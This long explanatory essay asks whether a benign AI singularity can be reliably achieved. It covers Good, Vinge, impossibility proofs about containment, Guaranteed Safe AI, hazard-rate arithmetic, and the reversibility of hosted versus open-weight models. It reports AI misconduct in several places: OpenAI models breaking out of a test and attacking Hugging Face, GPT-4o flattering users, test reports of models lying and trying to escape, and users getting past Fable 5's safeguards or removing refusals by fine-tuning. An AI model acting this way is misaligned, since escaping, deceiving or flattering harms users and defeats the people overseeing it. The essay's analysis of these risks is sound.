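# Can a benign singularity be reliably achieved once advanced AI is released?

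## What is a benign singularity, and why might it not be achievable reliably?

The technological singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technical progress, and beyond which human forecasts fail. A benign singularity is one after which humanity survives, fares well and keeps a real say in its future. Statisticians and science-fiction writers were the first to ask whether people could count on such an outcome, and the heads of AI companies now argue about it in public. Pessimists say people cannot count on it, because nobody can guarantee control of a machine more intelligent than people once it is in use, and developers who take the time to try will fall behind those who do not.

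### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its first careful statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The usual word today is superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. He called the resulting rapid rise in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion". The process behind it is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same.

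Whether this process explodes depends on how long each round takes. Suppose the first machine needs two years to produce its successor. If every later generation needs half as long as the one before, the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the entire series fits into four years. If every generation needs two years, progress is steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down. Good's reasoning supports the claim that there will be a next machine, but it does not show which of these patterns progress will follow.

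*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the same problem in economic terms. Progress in AI feeds back into AI research through capability (the share of research tasks that AI can perform) and efficiency (how much research AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power). A software-driven explosion occurs if this loop can sustain itself without growth in computing power or the number of human researchers. In the model, gains in efficiency alone eventually stall because the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many such tasks remain, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of their own work is automated.

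Good predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Under this condition, people could build the machine before knowing how to control it, but they could trust its instructions only if it were already docile. The first such machine must therefore be trustworthy by luck or by some method that people have worked out beforehand, and Good's condition does not specify a method.

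In 1965 Good was still an optimist, and he opened by writing that human survival depended on the early construction of the machine. By 1998 he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in that sentence, because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He wrote this in a biographical note that he submitted for an award but never read aloud, which Barrat describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

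### Vinge joins control to competition

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had by then made the fuller case in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he built on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and asked whether people could prevent or contain it. He took the word "singularity" from John von Neumann, who had used it in conversation about accelerating progress in general, but reserved it for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030.

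The engineer Eric Drexler thought that people could lock such machines up, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge disagreed, and asked his readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He regarded greater speed alone as the weak form of superhumanity. The strong form would differ from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's, which could not gain human insight just by running faster.

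Vinge's argument that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" is weaker than he made it sound. A human prisoner wants to leave, but a machine might not. Thinking faster also doesn't widen a narrow channel, because the prisoner must still wait for his slow masters to reply. Confinement is still difficult because the masters keep the prisoner to use his answers, and each answer they act on lets him affect the outside world. Restricting the channel makes the machine safer but also less useful. Computer scientists have since tried to turn the intuition into proofs.

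Vinge saw a similar trade-off in the other obvious remedy, building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than versions without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. This argument depends on how much the rules reduce the machine's ability, which Vinge did not try to estimate. If they reduce it only slightly, or if buyers prefer a machine that keeps to its rules, competition could favour the safer one.

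He also doubted that a ban would work. Even if every government feared the technology, he wrote, the economic and military advantages of new advances are so great that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He assumed that some capable party would always stay outside the ban.

Vinge still thought that people had some freedom to set the singularity's initial conditions, because they would be the ones to start it, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. He considered tools that amplify human intelligence as a gentler route, but was unsure about them because amplified individuals could become "a rather sinister elite". A few years later, in replies to critics whom the economist Robin Hanson had gathered, Vinge called the singularity one scenario among several. He wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer", and that a sudden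 one during an arms race between two states could be an extinction event. He also noted that many successful ideologies had presented their goal as both good and inevitable, whether or not it was either. That caution applies to his own claim that the singularity will happen if it can.

### The hopeful view

The best-known optimist is the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Kurzweil expects AI to reach the human level around 2029 and people and computers to essentially merge around 2045. If people do merge with their machines, much of the worry about control goes away, because there is no separate party to lose control to. But his dates are not evidence that the merger will happen before the machines surpass people. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recalls that the astronomer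 Martin Rees placed both Kurzweil and Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

That judgement is now dated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and senior staff from the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a milder optimistic case in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had begun and that living through it would feel manageable. He expected wonders to become routine, people to find new things to do as they did after the industrial revolution, and society to correct its mistakes as it went. Researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". His view has some merit, because gradual change gives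 people time to notice a fault while they can still fix it. Vinge also thought a slow transition would be much safer.

In Altman's plan, developers first solve the alignment problem, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. They make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely only after that. Pessimists say nobody can give such a guarantee, and Altman offered no evidence that this main condition will be met in time. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the AI companies, replied that by default things will not be fine.

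By July 2026 Altman was saying that the world is now "in the singularity". Much of the debate arose from an incident that month in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, was not persuaded that the singularity had arrived. He pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, that they could not sustain themselves, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

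### How capable the systems are in late 2026

People still direct AI research, with machines doing more and more of it. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini Neon among the newest models in November 2026. That month an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* treats the matter as settled, while Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) still calls it a "claimed proof". The evidence about AI research itself is more telling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models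 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though that figure rests on informal polls and interviews. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

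Experts disagree about where this leads. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, collects the sceptics' reasons. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that AI automates only short stretches of research, that returns to research diminish, and that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's figures are evidence against the last point, at least for one company and on that company's own index, but they do not refute the argument from diminishing returns. By contrast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

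### "Benign", "reliably" and "release"

A benign singularity must preserve people's agency as well as their survival, since they could live on in comfort with no influence over anything that matters. Vinge's own best case comes close to this, since he imagined that unaltered humans might receive kind treatment and even "the appearance of being masters", which would not give them a real say. Strategists at the RAND Corporation set a similar standard, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, quotes their aim of "humanity's survival with agency". This standard is hard to meet. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz describes a dispute, active by December 2026, over whether people could avoid handing power to a superintelligence even if it were aligned. He thinks that every known alternative looks worse once such a system exists.

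"Reliably" means with high probability across plausible conditions. A good outcome that depends on the most careful company staying in the lead, or on the change being slow, is possible but not reliable. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) sets a similar standard, arguing that humankind should not build strong AI unless developers can show that the machines are "reliably stable and obedient". He concedes that strong incentives will override this restraint.

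If a hundred powerful systems come into use, each with an independent 99% chance of never escaping control, the probability that all hundred stay under control is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. Real systems are not independent, because a shared fault can make many fail together and a shared safeguard can protect them all. Still, one well-behaved system, or one believable story with a happy ending, shows only that a good outcome is possible. Pessimists can accept this, and even that a good outcome is more likely than not, because a one-in-ten chance of permanent disaster would be enough to make it unreliable.

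"Release" covers any step that lets a system act or be used beyond its developer's closed tests. It takes three forms:

- **Internal use.** The developer's own staff put the system to work, for instance on AI research.
- **Hosted access.** Customers send requests to a system that runs on computers under the developer's control.
- **Open weights.** The developer publishes the model's learned parameters, and anyone can copy, run and alter them.

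Internal use of an AI system can count as release, because it can change the course of AI development before any customer uses the system. The models behind the speed-up that METR measured, for example, were ones that Anthropic had not offered to the public. As the Hugging Face attack shows, a system that breaks out of a test also acts on the world much as a released one does, although nobody decided to release it.

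### The argument in four premises

With these terms fixed, the pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can guarantee control of a far more capable system after its release.
2. Loss of control could be irreversible and very bad.
3. Rivalry makes careful developers cut safety or fall behind.
4. Past management of dangerous technology gives no sufficient ground for confidence.

Therefore people cannot rely on a benign outcome.

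The conclusion does not follow from the first premise alone. Bridges are reliable even though nobody can guarantee that one will stand, because engineers learn from collapses, build in wide safety margins, and draw on a long record with similar structures. Under the other premises, AI developers cannot rely on any of these methods. If loss of control is irreversible, nobody can learn from the worst failure. Rivalry reduces safety margins through what writers on AI call a race dynamic, in which each developer gains by sacrificing safety to move faster than its rivals. Economists have built formal models of this dynamic, which can lead to a coordination failure, an outcome worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. If the record with earlier technologies is poor, or those technologies are too unlike AI, that record cannot make up for the lack of experience with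 advanced AI.

An optimist does not have to refute everything on the list, but some refutations would achieve more than others. If people could recover from a loss of control, trial and error would work again, and Altman's picture of a society that learns as it goes would be fair. If developers had a dependable method of control that added little expense or delay, rivalry would give them little reason to skip it. Ending the rivalry would achieve less by itself. It would allow pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up, but the extra time would help only if more work can solve the problem of control.

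## Can anyone guarantee control of a superintelligent system?

Nobody knows how to build a controllable superintelligence, though it has not been proved impossible. The best-known impossibility proof shows that no single procedure can check every possible program for harm, but it does not rule out designing a particular system that engineers can check. The answer also depends on how strict the guarantee must be, since a very small risk may be acceptable even if zero risk is impossible.

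### Harm and the halting problem

Vinge based his doubts about confinement on a story about a fast-thinking prisoner. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) instead offered a theorem that starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The prediction would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

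Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I, and ask whether T stops on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect anyone, and then does something that harms people.
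4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so it harms people if and only if T stops on I.
5. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. No procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, suppose T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, so T stops only if the conjecture is false. The checker would have to settle the conjecture before it could declare HaltHarm safe. The same is true of any other question that can be expressed as whether a program stops.

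The theorem is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, the paper also assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program, that it may receive any input from the world, and that it can harm people. Checking this machine would then be as hard as checking all programs. The paper concludes that no algorithm can always stop the machine when it would do harm and always let it act when it would not.

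They conceded that an approximate checker could still work with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The theorem is weaker than even this suggests, because a checker can avoid clearing any harmful program by clearing only those it can prove harmless. Such a checker would also refuse some useful programs, perhaps nearly all of them. Theorists are still working on such limits, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a new impossibility theorem about gatekeeping AI agents.

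### Yampolskiy's wider claim

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes well beyond the halting problem. He concludes that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also work in easier cases. In his view, the most people can hope for is "Safer AI".

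Yampolskiy illustrates one of his arguments with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good. At each step, the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger decides less. In the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he concluded that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

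The trade-off is real, but the example does not show that the choice is so stark. Most passengers would be content with a car that pulls over safely and still obeys them if they change their minds. Yampolskiy rejects such compromises for superintelligence because he thinks partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake.

He also collected impossibility results from about a dozen other fields. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for combining people's preferences. Countries still hold elections, and some voting systems work much better than others. Such results rule out a perfect general solution, but collecting more of them does not show that every imperfect solution is dangerous.

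Yampolskiy's strongest point is that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest heavily in solving it, and he found no proof that superintelligence can be controlled, even in principle. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on the problem and himself a pessimist, who warned that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky distinguished a mathematical proof of impossibility from the admission "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy set out to prove impossibility, but much of his evidence supports only the weaker claim that no way to control superintelligence is apparent.

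In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared the builders of superintelligence to inventors of perpetual motion machines. They want a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable it becomes and whoever attacks it. No complex software meets that standard, so on his terms he is almost certainly right. More interestingly, he also pointed out that no human being has ever been perfectly safe either. Societies cope because people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain any one of them. A superintelligence would remove that equality and the protection it gives societies now.

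### Checking one program instead of all programs

The main reply to Alfonseca and colleagues was *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The paper pointed out that developers need to check only the program they intend to run. Mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers predict the behaviour of particular programs every day, and have proved that an operating system does what its designers specified.

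However, considering only one program doesn't avoid the problem if that program will run any other program on request, which is why Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence would do this. CSER's researchers replied that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. They accepted that such a system might still be too complex to predict in practice.

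*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) turns this reply into a design principle. Developers could start from a small set of components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which would yield an unlimited number of provably sound systems. The paper also calls for every such system to stop after a bounded number of steps, so that what it will do can always be computed in principle.

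That answer may still be impossible to get in practice. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in theory try every case, but a message of just 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible values. The guarantee can also fail when a developer turns a language model into an agent, because a model that always finishes its reply may never finish its work when run in a loop, unless the developer limits the number of rounds. Melo and colleagues also stress that a checkable system may behave badly when checked. A checker needs a precise rule for which outputs are acceptable, and they regard writing that rule as the main difficulty.

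Yampolskiy accepts CSER's reply in theory but doubts that it will matter. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he noted that a leading machine-learning conference drew some 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. He estimated that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, leaving a 91% chance that it would come from people who did not design it for safety. Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build such a system, since a few large companies lead the field and employ safety researchers themselves. His underlying worry is sounder than his estimate, because developers obtain today's models by training, which produces an enormous array of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as a design. CSER's reply applies to systems built to be checked, so it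 does not cover these models.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for building systems that people can check came from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They proposed to equip an AI system with three things:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
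- **A safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model.

A computer-controlled insulin pump is a simple example. The specification might be that the patient's blood sugar never falls below a certain level. The world model would be equations for how the body responds to insulin, with ranges of values to cover differences between patients. The verifier would have to prove that, for any values in those ranges, no dose the program can choose ever takes blood sugar below that level. Where a full proof can't be achieved, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

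They argued that testing cannot replace such a certificate. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. Developers also learn little from tests about situations unlike those tested, and powerful AI is likely to create such situations.

The plan's weak point is that its guarantee holds only inside the model. If the patient takes another drug that the equations leave out, the patient may be harmed even though the proof about the pump is still valid. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues more generally that a system can pass the verifier and still be "objectively catastrophic" if the world model is wrong in the relevant respect. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They required the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution, and they allowed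 for several models at once. But the more possibilities a model includes, the fewer actions the verifier can approve, so the system may be too restricted to be useful.

The specification is just as hard to get right. The pump's designers can settle on a blood-sugar level, but a general system would need definitions of harm and causation, which Dalrymple and colleagues admitted are not easy to formalise. Someone must also translate the intended rule correctly into mathematics. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on 303 reasoning problems and found that some translations distorted the original. With so few models and problems, the study is weak evidence of how often this happens. Regardless of the frequency, a proof can be flawless and still concern the wrong statement.

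Yampolskiy illustrated how both difficulties grow with a system's ability. Somebody who builds a tool for booking flights can list the mistakes to check for, such as a flight that leaves after the traveller must arrive. Nobody can write such a list for a system that discovers new physics, because its value lies in finding what people have not thought of. A world model that people write in advance is most likely to fail on those discoveries.

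Progress since 2024 has been more convincing on narrower guarantees. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority but notes that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), formal proofs can already secure many parts of the computer systems that AI runs on, for instance by establishing which files a process can read. AI that writes code may make such proofs easy enough to produce for wide use. They would remove whole classes of security flaws, but a proof about file access does not cover what happens when people act on an AI's advice.

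### The single critical try

The argument in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) does not depend on an impossibility theorem. Developers can practise on systems too weak to overpower humanity and learn from what goes wrong. But they argue that somebody will eventually build a system that could overpower humanity if it tried, and that control methods must work on that system the first time, because nobody would be able to try again after a failure.

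On this view, the difficulty comes from the conditions under which people must solve the problem. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would feel "very relaxed" if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failing. Yampolskiy also writes that people may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest.

The argument depends on a gap between practice and the real event, and there is some evidence for such a gap. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect virtual apples while monsters attacked it. It learned to pick up shields. When the researchers moved it to a setting with no monsters, it went on collecting shields it no longer needed. Its behaviour in training had not revealed whether it valued shields for protection or for their own sake.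 A more capable system might also behave well during development and become dangerous in use, so that developers notice the risk too late. The experiment shows that training can leave a system's aims unclear, but not that those aims will be dangerous, and the paper presents the wider argument as plausible but unproven.

One reply is that there may be no sharp divide between practice and the critical case. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, criticise Yudkowsky for treating advanced AI as a sudden event when its development is a continuing process with rising risks. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one may well work on the next, and serious but survivable failures will give warning. An intelligence explosion would weaken this reply by making the steps larger or leaving less time between them. Warnings also help only if developers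 respond to them, and a system can now cause damage during tests, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Other optimists argue that the problem may be easier than it looks. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expected much more money and talent to go into the problem once the danger became obvious. He added that engineers can freely design an AI's structure and goals, which no employer can do with an employee, and that they need only one approach that works. Paul Christiano argued that early failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it is hard. Baumann put the chance of success, meaning only that AI systems would follow their operators' goals, at about 90%, or about 80% after allowing for the opinions of others. If failure is permanent, even his optimistic estimate leaves a 10–20% chance of it, which is far too high to call control reliable.

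### When delaying a failure makes it worse

Cappelen and his co-authors drew a stranger conclusion from the rising risks, which they illustrate with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would then fall from a height that might kill her instead of one that breaks a few bones.

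They apply the same reasoning to AI. If a serious failure is certain to happen eventually, and failures do more damage as systems become more powerful, then a safety measure that postpones the first failure also makes it worse. So if people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not adopt the measure. The argument covers only failures that cause at least 10,000 deaths, so it does not recommend tolerating small faults.

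Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways out:

- **Optimism:** safety may improve faster than danger grows, so that the failure never comes.
- **Mitigation:** people may be able to limit the damage when it does come.
- **Holism:** looking only at the first failure may be a mistake, because people learn from failures and AI brings benefits in the meantime.

They doubt all three. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last. Causing harm doesn't require that kind of precision. Even if safety and danger stay in balance on average, a brief lapse does more damage as the systems grow more powerful.

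The paradox depends heavily on its first premise, because chalk could save the climber's life if she might reach the top. It also assumes that she keeps climbing. If she can come down instead, chalk that helps her hold on while she does so is useful, and a safety measure that gives people time to halt AI development could be valuable for the same reason. The paper itself mentions bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of its argument. The argument is mainly aimed at safety measures whose main effect is to make people comfortable with building something more dangerous.

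### How fast the hazard must fall

Whether failure is certain depends on the hazard rate, the chance of disaster in a given year if none has yet occurred. If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the cumulative risk is about 39%. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year, the cumulative risk stays below 2% over any number of years.

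| Yearly hazard, starting at 1% | Risk over 50 years | Risk over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every ten years | About 99% | Certain |
| Stays constant | About 39% | Certain |
| Falls by a tenth each year | About 9.5% | About 9.5% |
| Halves each year | Just under 2% | Just under 2% |

These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real hazard. They do show that the climber's certain failure depends on an assumption about how the hazard changes over time. If the hazard falls fast enough, humanity has a good chance of never suffering a disaster, even with an imperfect system. What Cappelen and colleagues call optimism amounts to expecting one of the cases in the lower half of the table.

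The hazard's starting level also matters. If the hazard is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk is about 19%, more than half of it in the first year. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect expect a very high hazard when the first system capable of taking over arrives, so a rapid decline afterwards would come too late. Those who expect gradual development think people can reduce the hazard before that point.

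New systems could also push the hazard back up, because each more capable model and each additional developer may bring risks that earlier safety work did not address. For the hazard to keep falling, safety would have to improve faster than these risks accumulate. If the hazard stops falling at some low level, the long-run risk depends on that level. A constant hazard would have to be about one in 5,000 a year to keep the total risk over 50 years at 1%.

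### A guarantee or an acceptable risk

Other industries operate with limits of this kind rather than guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Regulators can express such a limit as a societal risk curve, which sets the yearly frequency of accidents people will tolerate at each size, with lower frequencies for larger accidents. The developer then presents a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system stays within the limit.

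It is hard to show that a risk is very low. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass that test about 37% of the time, so 95% confidence would require about three million miles without a failure. Similarly, showing with 95% confidence that an AI system's yearly risk of disaster is below one in 5,000 would require about 15,000 system-years without a disaster. Thousands of copies running at once could accumulate that much experience quickly, but they would share the same faults, and the experience counts only if future conditions resemble past ones, which is unlikely if the system keeps becoming more capable.

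AI developers have tended to describe risk in terms other than probability. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, as Dalrymple and colleagues described them in 2024, sorted systems by how dangerous their abilities were, for instance by whether they substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Higher levels called for stronger precautions, but no level specified a probability of disaster. Test reports don't provide one either. In September 2026 Yampolskiy complained on The Great Simplification that companies release models even though the reports show them lying, cheating and trying to escape. His summary is sweeping, and tests are meant to find faults, but a list of faults does not show how often they will occur in use or how much harm they will do.

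Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers once a system passes some threshold of risk or ability. To release the system, a developer would have to give good evidence that the chance of disaster is below an agreed limit, but would not have to guarantee that it will never fail. Nobody yet has a method that could supply such evidence for a superintelligence.

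## What can still be undone after a system is released?

Developers who cannot show in advance that a system is safe could still release it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but only while they control every copy. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can switch the model off within hours, though it cannot reverse what the model has already done. Once other people have the weights, the company cannot switch off their copies.

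### Hosted models

Internal use is in principle the easiest release to reverse, because only the developer's staff must stop using the model. The code and research the model has already produced remain, though, and may be part of its successor. Hosted access adds customers who come to depend on the model, but the developer can still change, restrict or withdraw it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after the update led the model to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had looked good before the launch, and users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The company finished rolling out the update on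 Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback could not undo the bad advice users had received over several days.

In June 2026, Anthropic completely withdrew a model to comply with a US government order. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers reported that they had got round some of the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and on 12 June the government responded by barring foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government had lifted the order. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the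 reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disagreed that the flaw justified a recall and argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also reported that less capable models, including some from rivals, could find the same software vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as "a fragile truce".

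Both cases show that today's hosted models are technically easy to withdraw. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days. If hospitals, banks and ministries had relied on a system for years, switching it off could itself do serious damage, and its owners would be slower to try.

### Open weights

Developers of hosted models can monitor use, filter requests and ban users. None of these measures works reliably once anyone can run the model on their own computer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute also lists benefits. Users of open models can keep their data private, no provider can change or withdraw the model they rely on, and some safety research requires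 access to the weights.

After a model's weights are published, the main remaining safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests, which people who have the weights can often undo with further training. Researchers are trying to make safeguards that survive such tampering, but their tests differ so much that the results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common test, which subjects 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering. It tries each attack with many settings, since a defence that survives a badly tuned attack may fail against a better one. Even a defence that passed every current test would have to withstand techniques invented later, because the developer cannot update copies that others have already downloaded. AISI thinks that several measures together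 could reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests of ability, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

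AISI found a similar lag in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also warned that its results do not show whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

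The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. It found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, although its authors call their data imperfect. Correcting Epoch AI's figure by that much would give a lag of nearly eight months.

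Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models to prepare, for example by using a closed model to find and repair weaknesses before an open model lets anyone exploit them. But if open developers keep up and keep publishing, a careful company that keeps its weights private delays general access to a dangerous ability only by months. The open model may also be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later.

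### Stolen weights and self-replication

A developer can lose control of a model without deciding to publish it if someone steals the weights, and changing the passwords afterwards does not bring back the copy. Theft is less dangerous than publication in one respect, since a thief who keeps the weights secret limits how many people can misuse them, but that secrecy also means defenders may not know what they face. The thief still needs powerful computers to run a large model.

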